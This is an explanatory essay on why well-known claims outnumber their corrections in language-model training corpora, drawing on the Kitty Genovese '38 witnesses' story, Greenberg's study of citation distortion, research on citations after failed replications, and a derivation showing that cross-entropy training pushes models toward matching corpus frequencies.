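# How repeated claims gain weight in language model pretraining

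## What it means for a claim to be repeated in training text

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by predicting it across a very large collection of documents. These collections include newspapers, textbooks, blogs and course notes, whose writers borrow from one another, so a famous finding or anecdote can appear many times even if only one person gathered the evidence for it. A canonical claim is one so well known that most texts repeat it without checking it. A correction is a text that disputes the claim, reports a failure to replicate it or retracts it. Corrections tend to be much rarer than repetitions. How far this imbalance affects what a model tells its users depends partly on how training works and partly on what repetition is worth as evidence.

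### The thirty-eight witnesses

Early on 13 March 1964, Winston Moseley stabbed Catherine "Kitty" Genovese to death near her home in Kew Gardens, Queens, New York. The New York Times ran four paragraphs on the murder. Ten days later, its metropolitan editor, A. M. Rosenthal, had lunch with the police commissioner, Michael Murphy, who mentioned 38 witnesses. According to *Kitty, 40 Years Later* (Rasenberger, 2004), Rosenthal assigned the story to a reporter, Martin Gansberg, that afternoon.

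Gansberg's article ran on the front page on 27 March. He wrote in the opening sentence that 38 "respectable, law-abiding citizens" watched for more than half an hour while a killer stalked and stabbed a woman in three separate attacks. He added that nobody called the police during the assault and that one witness called after she was dead. The headline put the number at 37 because, according to the Queens news site QNS (2004), it left out a man who called a friend on Long Island for advice and then called the police too late.

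Newspapers as far away as Istanbul and Moscow carried the story, and Rosenthal turned it into a short book, *Thirty-Eight Witnesses*, that same year. In January 1965 The Saturday Evening Post credited the Times with discovering that 38 citizens "either saw or heard a part" of the murder, a passage the magazine's *The Murder of Kitty Genovese* (2014) quotes from its archive. That wording is more careful than the original, but it did not catch on.

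The case also prompted the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley to run the experiments that established the bystander effect, in which people are more likely to help when they are alone than when others are present. Textbooks then used the murder to introduce the experiments. Manning, Levine and Collins (2007), in *The Kitty Genovese Murder and the Social Psychology of Helping*, examined ten of the most popular undergraduate textbooks and found the story in all of them. Every book gave the impression that Genovese died on the street, where others could see, and claimed that nobody intervened or called the police until she was dead. Eight said that the 38 watched from their windows. Eliot Aronson, whose *The Social Animal* they chose as an example because they thought it a good textbook, wrote that the neighbours stayed at their windows "in fascination" for 30 minutes. His description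 relies heavily on Gansberg's article.

Manning and colleagues then drew on the trial transcript and on a long analysis of the case that Joseph De May, a maritime lawyer living in Kew Gardens, had published on a neighbourhood history site, Old Kew Gardens (2004). Five residents of the apartments overlooking the street testified at the trial. Three of them had seen Genovese and Moseley together, but none of the three reported seeing the stabbing. One, Robert Mozer, shouted at Moseley, who ran off. Genovese got up and walked slowly round the corner of the building, out of the eyewitnesses' sight. Moseley came back and found her in a stairwell at the rear, where he made a second, fatal attack that only one known witness could have seen.

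It is less clear whether anyone called the police early. A former police officer, who was 15 at the time, swore in an affidavit that his father called them after the first attack, and other residents made similar claims in the 1990s. Manning and colleagues do not treat these late recollections as proof. They conclude that the available evidence does not support any of the three elements of the textbook story: that there were 38 witnesses, that they watched from their windows for a long time, and that they did nothing.

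None of this clears the neighbours entirely. Charles Skoller, who helped prosecute Moseley, told Rasenberger that his office found only half a dozen usable witnesses who saw what was going on, but he also believed that many people, possibly more than 38, heard the screams. It also doesn't undermine the bystander effect, which rests on experiments and which Manning and colleagues call one of the most robust findings in psychology. According to the textbook publisher Macmillan Learning (2014), Latané responded that the precise number of witnesses is a small "t" truth. The canonical claim at issue is therefore only that 38 people watched a murder for half an hour and did nothing.

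The Times corrected its account slowly. By 1984 it was reporting two attacks instead of three. In 2004 it printed Rasenberger's article, which presented both De May's case and Rosenthal's defence of the original ("There may have been 38, there may have been 39"). In its obituary of Moseley in April 2016, the paper called the 1964 account "flawed" and conceded that it had "grossly exaggerated the number of witnesses and what they had perceived". That October, it added an editor's note to the online version of Gansberg's article.

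### Tokens, corpora and pretraining

The original, the textbooks and the obituary can all end up in a corpus, the collection of documents on which developers train a model. Developers gather a corpus in bulk, mostly from the web, and add books, reference works and computer code. They filter out a good deal of spam and bad writing, but they cannot fact-check every page.

Before training, software cuts the text into tokens. A common word is usually one token, while a rarer word or a surname such as Genovese may take several. Punctuation marks count as tokens too. Each model works with a fixed list of tokens, usually tens of thousands or more.

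Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model receives a stretch of text from the corpus and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, by a tiny amount, so that the token that came next in the document would have received a higher probability. This happens at every position in every document, which for a large modern model means trillions of adjustments.

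Pretraining scores a model on how well it predicts each document's wording, whether or not that wording is true. *Critically Evaluating Competing Theories* (Sagarin and Lawler-Sagarin, 2005), which presents an exercise for psychology teachers, describes "a murder observed by 38 witnesses, none of whom called the police". A model that has read as far as "observed by" scores well if it gives a high probability to "38" and badly if it favours "six", even though six is much closer to the trial evidence. Rasenberger's article in American Heritage, *The Myths Surrounding Kitty Genovese's Murder*, puts the true number of eyewitnesses at six or seven, so on that text the same model would score better by favouring the smaller number.

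The truth can still be useful to a pretrained model for prediction, because the likely next words depend on context. The model can learn to expect "38" in the middle of a textbook chapter and "six or seven" in an article that has just announced a debunking. A bare question ("How many people watched Kitty Genovese die?") supplies no such context, so the model has to fall back on what is likely given the mix of documents in the corpus. Developers later train the model to answer questions, and that training builds on what the model learned in pretraining.

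### What a raw count mixes together

Searching a corpus for pages that mention Genovese and the number 38 would give one total that combines four different things.

Some of the pages will be reprints, verbatim or almost verbatim copies of an earlier text. One course website carries Gansberg's *Thirty-Eight Who Saw Murder Didn't Call the Police* (1964) under that title, though the newspaper's headline had 37. Where the newspaper wrote that "the sound of their voices" frightened the killer off, the copy has "their chatter". A second course website has the same altered phrase and adds a paragraph above the article about the prize it won. The two sites are unlikely to have made the same change independently, so both probably come from an earlier copy, and neither adds any evidence about the murder.

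Retellings are harder to spot than exact copies because they repeat a claim in different words, without new evidence. Shared errors reveal them, and historians of manuscripts use such errors in the same way to work out which copy descends from which. In the Kitty Genovese case, the New York Times reported a third attack that never happened, based on confused police accounts, and had dropped it by 1984. Yet Malcolm Gladwell's bestseller *The Tipping Point* (2000) still described three attacks, as Rasenberger points out. So did an anniversary item in the journalism magazine CJR, *And that's the way it was* (2013), which also had dozens of neighbours looking on. Teaching also spreads the story. On the academic blog Crooked Timber (2014), a teacher describes telling a class that the story had been discredited, after which a student who was revising it for a test that day recited the standard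 version. Another student, a psychology major who heard about the case in every class she took, had thought the teacher was joking.

Independent confirmation of a claim requires a source whose evidence was not taken from another source already counted. There seems to be none for the number 38. Murphy, the police commissioner, gave it to Rosenthal over lunch. Kevin Cook, who wrote a book about the case, told NPR in 2014 that he had found a file of the first police interviews. He counted 49 witnesses in it, because some entries covered two or three people from one apartment. He believed that a civil servant had given Murphy the number of entries. This is a guess, but it fits the fact that nobody has ever produced a list of the 38. The independent checks that do exist count against the number. Manning and colleagues cite John Melia, a Daily News reporter, who wrote in 1984 that a journalist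 sent to look into the original story had told his editor not to run it because there were fewer witnesses than claimed.

Some of the pages will dispute the claim. A crude count can easily treat these as support, since a writer correcting a famous sentence usually has to quote it. The 2004 article, the American Heritage piece, the 2007 paper and the 2016 obituary all reproduce Gansberg's opening sentence. Training on any of them trains the model once more to predict the sentence about the 38 citizens, which appears before the objection.

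Corrections can also share a source. The Wilson Quarterly's *Kitty Genovese, Revised* is a digest of Rasenberger's American Heritage article, which relied on De May, as did Rasenberger's 2004 article and, in part, Manning and colleagues. Reprints can also repeat a correction's own mistakes. The Bend Bulletin's *His killing of Genovese shocked the nation* (2016) reprints the Times obituary, which says that a "70-year-old woman" cradled the dying Genovese. This was almost certainly her neighbour Sophia Farrar, who would have been in her mid-thirties, since the Los Angeles Times (2020) gave her age as 92 when she died that year.

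### An invented corpus

Nobody has published a full count of the Genovese texts in a training corpus, sorted in this way, so this example uses an invented corpus with round numbers, loosely modelled on the case. It contains 410 documents about one canonical claim, and all the reprints and retellings go back to a single newspaper article.

| Kind of document (invented figures) | Number | Share of the 410 | Where its evidence comes from |
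|---|---|---|---|
| Reprints of the article | 100 | 24.4% | The article |
| Retellings in different words | 300 | 73.2% | The article |
| Independent confirmations | 0 | 0% | None |
| Corrections | 10 | 2.4% | Between one and ten investigations |

The claim appears in 400 documents and its corrections appear in 10. Software that removes repeated text might collapse the 100 reprints into one copy, which would leave 301 documents to 10, still about thirty to one. The claim has one independent source, and the corrections have at least one of their own.

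The last count is the best evidence of the three. Suppose a writer always repeats a true claim but repeats a false one only with probability *q*, because the writer may check it and drop it. Each independent repetition then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 1/*q*. For writers who copy without checking, *q* is 1, so their repetitions leave the odds unchanged, however many there are. Even slight checking would add up, though. If each of the 300 retellers had an independent 1% chance of catching a false story, *q* would be 0.99, and their retellings together would multiply the odds by about 20.

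Repetition can in principle be evidence for a claim, but for a canonical claim it is usually much weaker evidence than that factor of 20 suggests, because the retellers read the same article or textbook and repeat the same errors. There is also a selection problem, since the corpus includes the 300 writers who repeated the story but has no record of how many looked into it and left it out.

Counting sources also has limits, because it ignores how reliable each one is. A source with a trial transcript behind it deserves more weight than one based on a remark over lunch. The value of the evidence also depends on the question. "38 witnesses" is the correct answer to what the Times reported in 1964, and the 400 documents are good evidence for that, but they are poor evidence of how many people watched the murder.

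A model trained on the invented corpus gets no labels showing which documents are copies, which are paraphrases and which rest on an investigation. It is only scored on how well it predicts each of the 410 texts. There is a strong case that its answer to the second question should weigh one source against the evidence of another, rather than reflect a count of 400 to 10 or 301 to 10. Which of these the answer does reflect depends on how training turns the texts into probabilities.

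## Why well-known findings are repeated more than their corrections

The invented corpus had forty repetitions of a claim for every correction. Counting both in a real corpus would take an enormous amount of reading, but researchers have done it on a smaller scale with journal articles, which list their sources. From those lists, researchers can work out how often scientists repeat a finding, how often they mention the evidence against it and, sometimes, whether the source they cite supports them.

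### One belief about a muscle disease

Inclusion body myositis is a muscle disease. Many specialists believe that patients' muscle fibres produce beta amyloid, a protein known for its role in brain damage in Alzheimer's disease, and that it injures the fibres. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), Greenberg, a neurologist at Harvard Medical School, investigated how that belief had spread. He collected every statement of the claim he could find and looked at which papers each author had cited in support, but did no experiments on the claim itself.

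He searched PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, and found 766 English-language papers that might contain relevant statements. Of these, 242 discussed whether beta amyloid, or the molecules from which cells make it, is abnormally present in patients' muscle. He copied out the statements and recorded the citations behind them. Then he sorted the papers by type (experiments on patients' muscle, reviews of the disease, experiments on animals or cell cultures, and everything else) and labelled each citation supportive, neutral or critical. A colleague checked 17% of the extracted text, including all the papers with data from patients. Of the 675 citations in the resulting network, 636 supported the belief, 18 were neutral and 21 were critical.

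The supporting evidence was weak. Four widely cited papers reported finding the molecules in patients' muscle, but all four came from one laboratory, and two probably described mostly the same data without citing each other. Greenberg criticized the papers for not giving the number of affected fibres and for using reagents that could not reliably distinguish beta amyloid from its precursor.

Six other papers contained data that weakened or refuted the claim. Three came from independent laboratories, which examined 35 patients in all. Their researchers found no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, in biopsies that typically contain thousands of fibres. Two more papers came from the laboratory behind the supportive papers. Its researchers had also found the precursor molecules in regenerating muscle fibres in other diseases, so the molecules were not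 specific to this one.

### Bias, amplification and invention

Greenberg named three distortions that turned this evidence into an accepted fact. One of them, citation bias, means systematically ignoring papers that conflict with a claim. The ten papers with patient data received 214 citations. The four supportive papers got 94% of these, or about 50 each, and the six critical papers got 6%, or about two each. The laboratory's reputation doesn't explain the gap, because the neglected papers included two of its own. Its researchers never cited one of those two again, although they made 104 citations about beta amyloid to other papers with data. Nobody published a rebuttal of the critical results.

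Amplification is the growth of a belief through citations to papers that contain no data on it. Greenberg measured it by counting citation paths, the chains of references that lead from one paper to another. He found 220,553 paths supporting the belief. Of all the paths in the network, 95% ran through four review articles by a single research group, compared with 8% for four papers picked at random.

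The number of paths is so large because a single new citation can add several. Suppose that a review cites four experiments and 50 later papers cite the review. That makes 54 citations but 254 paths, since a reader can go from each of the 50 papers to the review and on to each of the four experiments. If another 50 papers each cite one of those 50, each adds six paths and the total reaches 554, though there are still only four experiments. In Greenberg's network, supportive citations grew sevenfold between 1996 and 2007, while supportive paths grew 777-fold. The 21 critical citations formed only 28 paths, because hardly anyone cited the papers that made them. The figure of 220,553 therefore measures how easily someone following references would arrive at the belief, and has almost nothing to do with how much evidence there was.

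Invention covers several ways of creating a fact through citation. In the clearest example, one of the supportive papers suggested that beta amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later paper cited it for the flat statement that the deposits come before other damage. In all, 27 papers made some version of this claim, using 37 citations, nine of which were to papers that contained nothing about timing. Some authors also presented conference abstracts as if they were full papers, which made the claims in them look peer reviewed.

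Greenberg classes citation diversion, which is citing a paper for something other than its findings, as one form of invention. In one study, researchers found no beta amyloid or precursor protein in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Three papers cited this as confirmation. Greenberg allows that "confirm" is perhaps open to interpretation, but over the next ten years those three citations grew into 7,848 supportive citation paths. *Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications*, which describes software for finding such errors, calls them quotation errors and notes that people have trouble spotting them. A reader has to open the cited paper to catch one.

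To test the effect of citation bias alone, Greenberg simulated a network in which every author who had supported the claim also acknowledged the critical findings available at the time. He then identified the most authoritative papers with an algorithm similar to those search engines use to rank web pages. The top ten papers in the real network all supported the belief, but in the simulated network, five of the six neglected papers were also ranked as authorities.

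This is good evidence that omission gave the belief its standing, but it doesn't settle whether the belief is false. The case is also a limited guide to science in general, because Greenberg chose a single belief in his own specialty, one laboratory dominated the field, and he did most of the reading and classifying himself. He acknowledges that others might reasonably interpret some of the statements differently.

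### Why scientists leave things out

Very little of this requires dishonesty. Greenberg points out that researchers who get a negative result have nothing more to write about, so they rarely mention it again, whereas a positive result can lead to a series of papers. No review article mentioned the critical data, so many authors may never have heard of them. Funding has a similar effect, since grant applicants need a strong hypothesis based on the current literature. Greenberg used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain nine funded proposals that discussed beta amyloid in the disease, and found citation bias or invention in eight of them.

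He suggests that the belief may be an information cascade, in which people find it advantageous to accept the prevailing view over what they know privately. In theory, an unsound cascade should collapse quickly once someone exposes it, but he doubts that this happens in medicine.

Researchers can also forget contrary findings they know well. In *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, Dorothy Bishop describes how she used to cite three twin studies in her talks that all found children's language disorders to be strongly genetic. For a year or two she left out a fourth study, from 2005, which had found otherwise, although she knew its results well and had collaborated with its authors. She noticed the omission only when she checked the literature for a review.

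Authors may also cite a paper that they know only from someone else's description. *Detecting Invisible Triangular Citations in Biomedical Research Using a Dual-Threshold Framework* calls this an invisible triangular citation. An author learns about an original document from an intermediary, then cites the original and leaves the intermediary out. The citation looks like a separate reading of the source, although the author has only repeated the intermediary's description. The nine citations Greenberg found to papers with nothing about timing in them are what one would expect if some authors worked this way, though he could not see what they had read.

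### Citation bias in other fields

Researchers had noticed the problem long before 2009. In *Citation bias*, Gøtzsche recounts how in 1987 he compared the earlier trials that authors cited in reports of rheumatoid arthritis drug trials with those they could have cited. In 44 articles the authors favoured trials with good results for the new drug, in 22 they did the opposite, and in ten their selection was neutral.

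He also summarises a 2017 review by Duyx and colleagues, who combined 52 studies of citation bias from across the sciences. They found that papers with statistically significant results received 1.6 times as many citations as papers without. Papers whose positive conclusions supported their authors' position received 2.7 times as many. Citations varied with the prestige of the journal but not with the quality of the research.

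These ratios are far smaller than the one in Greenberg's network, where each supportive paper had over twenty times as many citations as each critical one. His case looks like an extreme version of a common and fairly mild tendency. There are exceptions. Gøtzsche mentions a study in which writers of reviews on pneumococcal vaccines were twice as likely to cite a trial if it was unfavourable. The unfavourable trials were mostly newer, so the writers may simply have preferred recent work.

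Researchers disagree about whether to adjust for journal prestige when comparing citations. In one study of 458 articles, those with significant results received twice as many citations as those with non-significant results, but the difference disappeared after adjusting for the journal's impact factor, a measure of how often its papers are cited. Gøtzsche thinks this adjustment is a mistake, because getting into a prestigious journal is one of the ways a positive result wins citations. His argument is stronger if the question is how often people encounter a claim, because the adjustment removes the extra exposure a positive result gets from appearing in a journal like *Nature*.

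Even a mild bias can badly distort a field's view of the evidence. In 2005 Gøtzsche and a colleague looked at 38 review articles that recommended physical measures against house dust mites for people with asthma. Of these, 27 cited a higher share of favourable trials than the literature contained, and only one cited a lower share. The trial cited most often had seven patients in each group. Gøtzsche had a stake in the dispute because his own group had concluded that the measures don't work, but the group's latest review covers 55 trials and 3,121 patients.

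### After the correction comes out

In all these cases the favourable and unfavourable results circulated at the same time, but the correction of a well-known claim usually arrives years after the claim. *Persistence of Contradicted Claims in the Literature* (Tatsioni, Bonitsis and Ioannidis, 2007) examined what happens after such a correction. In 1993, two observational studies, which followed people who had chosen for themselves whether to take vitamin E, linked the vitamin to a roughly 40% lower risk of heart disease. In 2000, a large randomised trial called HOPE found no benefit. Tatsioni and colleagues collected 172 articles from 1997, 2001 and 2005 that cited the original studies, and two readers independently judged each article as favourable to vitamin E, unfavourable or undecided.

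They repeated the exercise for two other claims, that beta-carotene prevents cancer and that oestrogen prevents dementia. Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues (2021) did something similar for psychology in *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result*. They chose four effects that teams of laboratories had failed to reproduce using samples 23 to 211 times the size of the originals. Two well-known ones are ego depletion, the idea that using self-control leaves people with less of it, and facial feedback, the idea that people's expressions influence their feelings. The table gives the share of articles citing the original work that were favourable to the claim.

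| Claim | Evidence against it | Favourable before | Favourable after | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin E prevents heart disease | Randomised trial, 2000 | 77.4% (1997) | 50.0% (2005) | Tatsioni and colleagues |
| Beta-carotene prevents cancer | Three randomised trials, 1994–1996 | Not counted | 62.5% (2006) | Tatsioni and colleagues |
| Oestrogen prevents dementia | Randomised trial, 2004 | Not counted | 61.7% (2006) | Tatsioni and colleagues |
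| Ego depletion | Replication in 23 laboratories, 2016 | 79% | 77% | Hardwicke and colleagues |
| Facial feedback | Replication in 17 laboratories, 2016 | 88% | 78% | Hardwicke and colleagues |

Vitamin E is the most encouraging case, but only some articles reflected the correction. Among articles that cited HOPE as well as the original studies, the odds of a favourable verdict were about 20 times lower than in 1997. Articles that did not cite HOPE showed no clear change. Articles in specialist journals were also much more likely to be favourable than those in general medical journals. The beta-carotene sample has only 16 articles, but nine of the ten favourable ones cited none of the trials that had contradicted the claim a decade earlier.

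In psychology, too, most authors who cited the original work left out the replication. In 2019, only 18% of the articles citing the 1998 ego depletion study also cited the 2016 replication. For facial feedback, the figure rose from 13% to 41% over the three years after the replication. Of the 60 articles that cited a replication but still cited the original favourably, about half contained an argument for doing so, usually that the replication differed from the original in some important way.

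Such arguments are easier to excuse than the omissions because they can be right. A failed replication doesn't prove that the original was wrong, as Hardwicke and colleagues stress, and some of the objections that Tatsioni and colleagues collected, such as those about the dose or form of vitamin E, were at least possible.

Both studies probably overstate how widely the original claim is still believed, because they start from articles that cite it. People who have stopped believing it may have stopped citing it. By 2006 the two vitamin E papers were receiving 20% of the citations they had at their peak, while other papers from the same journal and year were still getting 55% of theirs. Tatsioni and colleagues also sampled 29 articles from 2005 that cited HOPE, whether or not they cited the earlier studies, and only six were favourable to vitamin E. The ego depletion replication had 258 citations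 by the end of 2019, and 136 of them came from articles that also cited the 1998 study.

Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, compared the citations that 228 psychology papers received after failing to replicate with the number predicted from their earlier citations. They estimated a drop of 14%, which grew over time. They could not rule out other causes, such as a general loss of confidence in the methods of older studies. They also did not separate favourable citations from critical ones, and they think favourable citations probably fell by more than 14%. Even so, most of the repetition of these findings would remain.

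### Are unreliable findings cited more?

Findings that fail to replicate may even be cited more than findings that hold up. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, used three large projects that had repeated experiments from leading journals in psychology, economics and general science. According to Times Higher Education's *Studies that fail to replicate ‘get more citations’*, they analysed 80 replications and found that papers that failed to replicate received on average 16 more citations a year than papers that replicated. For papers in *Nature* and *Science*, the gap was 38 to 44 a year. It did not shrink after the failures were published, and only 12% of the later citations acknowledged them.

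The authors suggest that reviewers and editors apply lower standards to interesting results, and that people cite those results more. This is plausible, but the finding itself is less certain than the headlines made it sound. The comparison for *Nature* and *Science* rests on eight papers that failed to replicate and 13 that succeeded. Among the originals that Hardwicke and colleagues studied, citation counts ranged from 36 to 1,974, so one or two famous papers can change an average a lot.

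Schafmeister (2021), in *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns*, and von Hippel (2022) did not find the same pattern when they looked at studies from the psychology project, one of the three that Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had used. According to Clark and colleagues, both found that papers that replicated had slightly more citations and papers that failed had slightly fewer, but neither difference was close to statistically significant. Clark and colleagues compared each failed paper with its own past because papers that fail may differ from papers that replicate in ways that affect citations from the start.

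The evidence indicates that papers lose few citations after failing to replicate, and that few later citations mention the failure. Von Hippel estimated that 3% of these citations were critical, and Serra-Garcia and Gneezy estimated 12%. The evidence does not establish that false findings spread better than true ones, but that question matters less for a training corpus.

The imbalance is worse because a finding gathers citations before its correction appears. The 1998 ego depletion study had 1,974 citations by the end of 2019 and was being cited just under 200 times a year at the time of its failed replication, so well over half of the articles citing it came out before there was any replication to mention. Nobody revises those articles afterward, so a corpus that covers the whole period contains every one as originally written.

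### Retraction

A journal can go further and retract a paper, usually for misconduct or an error serious enough to make its conclusions unreliable. Retraction is the most explicit correction in science, but Hardwicke and colleagues cite work by Budd and colleagues (1998) and Fernández and Vadillo (2020) reporting that retracted articles can still receive favourable citations.

Retracted findings keep being repeated partly because a retraction notice is a separate document from the paper, and someone who has already saved a copy may never see it. In 2019 Zotero, a program that researchers use to store references, began to warn users when an article in its database had been retracted. Hardwicke and colleagues raise the possibility of a similar alert for failed replications but say it would be harder, because software can look up a retraction, while deciding whether one study is a relevant replication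 of another takes scientific judgement.

The original authors may have more influence than any alert. *Editorial Decisions May Perpetuate Belief in Invalid Research Findings* reports experiments in which readers' belief in a finding dropped sharply when its authors acknowledged that new data had invalidated it. But such concessions can't be relied on, and other people also defend findings. Hardwicke and colleagues found 45 articles that included arguments defending an original result, only three of which involved the original authors.

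### Textbooks and the press

Writers outside the journals usually give fewer references, and corrections become harder to find. *Psychology, replication & beyond* quotes the psychologist Roger Giner-Sorolla's complaint that textbooks and press reports often base their conclusions on single influential articles without waiting for independent laboratories to repeat the work. This is his judgement, not a count, but it fits the story of Kitty Genovese's 38 witnesses, which appeared in all ten textbooks that Manning and colleagues examined.

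A retelling can also alter a claim. For example, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found that papers that failed to replicate had, on average, 153 more citations each than papers that replicated. Big Think's *Studies likely to be wrong have 153 more citations* reported this correctly, but the press release from the researchers' own university, UC San Diego's *A New Replication Crisis*, described papers that replicate as "cited 153 times less". A reader could take that to mean either 153 fewer citations or one citation for every 153.

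The Swiss research magazine Horizons read it the second way, or made the same mistake independently. Its article *Non-replicable work is gaining more citations* said that failed papers were cited "over 150 times more often", and the line under the headline put the figure at up to 300 times. This can't be right, because at a ratio of 150, a failed paper with 300 citations would correspond to a successful one with two.

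Greenberg's study was also misreported. Kent Anderson, writing on the publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen, placed the muscle damage in Alzheimer's patients, although Greenberg had studied a belief about inclusion body myositis. Anderson's summary is otherwise mostly accurate, and he approved of the study. He probably just merged two diseases that appear close together in the study's opening lines. Anyone who relied on his post would pass on this ordinary mistake.

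### When repetition is earned

Most of what textbooks and encyclopaedias repeat is true, and people repeat it because it is useful and has held up, so repetition is not a bad sign. Replication projects tend to test new and surprising results from leading journals, which are some of the riskiest claims in science, rather than settled facts such as the boiling point of water. Their failure rates therefore don't apply to everything that people repeat.

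Prominent research findings are refuted outright less often than the cases above might suggest. Ioannidis (2005), in *Contradicted and Initially Stronger Effects in Highly Cited Clinical Research*, followed up 49 medical studies with more than 1,000 citations each. According to Goldacre (2017), in *Studies of studies show that we get things wrong*, 45 of them had found a treatment effective. Later research confirmed about half of these, contradicted seven (16%), and found a weaker effect than the original study for another seven. The rest had gone largely untested, as is common. *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* identified 89 more recent studies, of which only 24 had a suitable replication.

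More recent work has not settled the general rate. Tyner and colleagues (2026), in an article discussed on the blog Replication Index, reported that about half of the originally significant claims they examined replicated. That could mean that most of the original effects were real but the new studies had only about an even chance of detecting them again, or that many of the original claims were false.

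Critics also make mistakes. In 1995 the journalist Gary Taubes published an article in *Science* that questioned many associations from epidemiology, the study of disease in populations. It has been cited more than 1,000 times. *Epidemiology beyond its limits* compares 53 of his examples with current evidence. About a quarter of the associations he had presented as doubtful are now widely accepted as causal, including the links between alcohol and breast cancer and between tanning devices and melanoma. A reader who gave every published objection the same weight as the finding it disputed would have been wrong about these.

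Scientists leave out most of the studies they could cite, whichever side those studies support, so an omission does not always protect a false claim. Gøtzsche describes the case of aprotinin, a drug that reduces the need for blood transfusions during surgery. The evidence for it had become stable by the twelfth trial, but researchers kept running new trials, and a typical report cited only 20% of the earlier ones. The drug's supporters were neglecting evidence for a true finding.

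Well-known findings have to be repeated more often than their corrections, because an article that gave the full history of trials and objections with every passing mention of vitamin E would be unreadable, and most readers wouldn't need that history. Hardwicke and colleagues propose that researchers rely less on individual studies and more on up-to-date summaries of the evidence. Gøtzsche recommends citing a systematic review, in which researchers search for all the relevant studies instead of choosing the ones they remember. Citing a review in support of a claim can count as amplification by Greenberg's definition, since reviews often contain no new data. The reviews in his network had gathered the supportive papers and left out the critical ones, whereas a thorough systematic review of the same question would have had to include both.

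## How the training objective turns counts into probabilities

Pretraining uses the same formula, the cross-entropy loss, to score a model's predictions on the many texts that repeat a claim and the few that correct it. If 400 documents repeat a claim and 10 correct it, this loss largely determines how much probability the model gives each version.

### The loss and its lowest point

At each position, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0 if that probability was 1, 0.69 if it was 0.5, and 4.6 if it was 0.01. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss over the corpus.

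To find the probabilities with the lowest average loss, take every place in the corpus where the same preceding text, or context, occurs. Let *f(w)* be the share of those places where the token *w* came next, and let *p(w)* be the probability that the model gives to *w*. The average loss over these places is

L(p) = −Σ f(w) log p(w),

where the sum runs over the tokens that actually came next somewhere. A model that sets every *p(w)* equal to *f(w)* has the loss L(f). Any other model exceeds it by

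L(p) − L(f) = −Σ f(w) log [p(w) / f(w)].

For any positive number *x*, log *x* is at most *x* − 1, and the two are equal only when *x* is 1. So Σ f(w) log [p(w) / f(w)] is at most Σ [p(w) − f(w)]. This second sum is at most zero, because the shares add up to 1 and the model's probabilities for these tokens add up to no more than 1. The excess is therefore never negative, and it is zero only when *p(w)* equals *f(w)* for every token. The loss is lowest under frequency matching, when the model gives each continuation a probability equal to its share in the text.

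The excess is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, state that the loss over all contexts has a single minimum, where the model reproduces the corpus's probabilities in every context that occurs in the corpus. They also warn that no real model can be expected to reach this minimum, because the data are finite, the training is imperfect, and the model may be unable to represent the exact probabilities. Training pushes a model towards matching the corpus's frequencies, but the finished model may be some way off.

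Large models seem to get fairly close. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that if a model systematically gave too much probability to the texts it rated as likely, scaling those probabilities down would lower its loss, so training should already have done it. They reproduce an OpenAI chart in which GPT-4, after pretraining alone, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, meaning that the answers it rated 70% likely were right about 70% of the time. Its calibration was worse after reinforcement learning.

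This kind of calibration does not protect against a canonical claim that is false. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) states that a pretrained model's confidence is reliable when its training data represent the task well. Most of what the corpus repeats hundreds of times is true, so a model can be right on 97% of the answers it rates at 97% while the story of the 38 witnesses is among the 3% it gets wrong. A test that averages over thousands of questions would not reveal this error.

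### The same claim in different contexts

Suppose all 410 documents in the invented corpus use the same words before the number of witnesses, and that 400 of them then give 38 and ten give a smaller number. A model that matches these frequencies gives 38 a probability of 400/410, or 97.6%, and has an average loss of 0.115 at that position. A model that gave 38 a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.693. Raising the probability to 99.9% would also increase the loss, to 0.169, because the ten corrections would each have a loss of 6.9.

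If software samples the model's answers from these probabilities, a user will see a smaller number in about one of every 41 answers, but never if the software always picks the most likely token.

Real documents vary in wording, so the claim's share depends on the context. Suppose 12 of the 410 documents open like an archival review, with a line about going back to the trial transcript, and nine of those 12 are corrections. After such an opening, a model that matches these frequencies gives the claim a probability of 3/12, or 25%. Only one of the other 398 documents is a correction, so after their openings the model gives the claim 99.7%. The average over all 410 documents is 97.6%, but someone who starts with a textbook sentence will get the claim almost every time, and someone who starts with a line about court records will usually get the correction.

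*Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (2026), a small study, found something similar for "may" and "must", which can express permission or obligation ("you must leave") or a judgement of likelihood ("you must be tired"). In general English, 83% of uses of "may" concern likelihood, compared with 16% of uses of "must". The models followed these frequencies only when the surrounding text did not help to distinguish the meanings. The evidence is modest because the study assumed, without checking, that the models' training data had the same proportions as general English.

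*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) presents a formal model in which corpus counts act as a prior, a starting preference that the evidence in a prompt has to overcome. If the corpus pairs one of two possible answers with the topic much more often, the language model may give that answer even when the prompt supports the other. In the Genovese case, a user could paste in the trial testimony, ask how many people saw the stabbing, and still get 38. The framework describes how that could happen and uses counts as a stand-in for whatever the model has learned, so it cannot show how often it happens.

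Corrections that quote the claim also raise the count for its wording. Suppose all ten corrections in the invented corpus quoted Gansberg's opening sentence, as several real ones do, and the other 400 documents contained it too. The sentence, including the number 38, would then appear in 410 documents instead of 400. A model that matched these frequencies would give 38 a probability of 100% at that point in the sentence. The objection in the next paragraph of each correction would affect only what the model predicts after the quotation.

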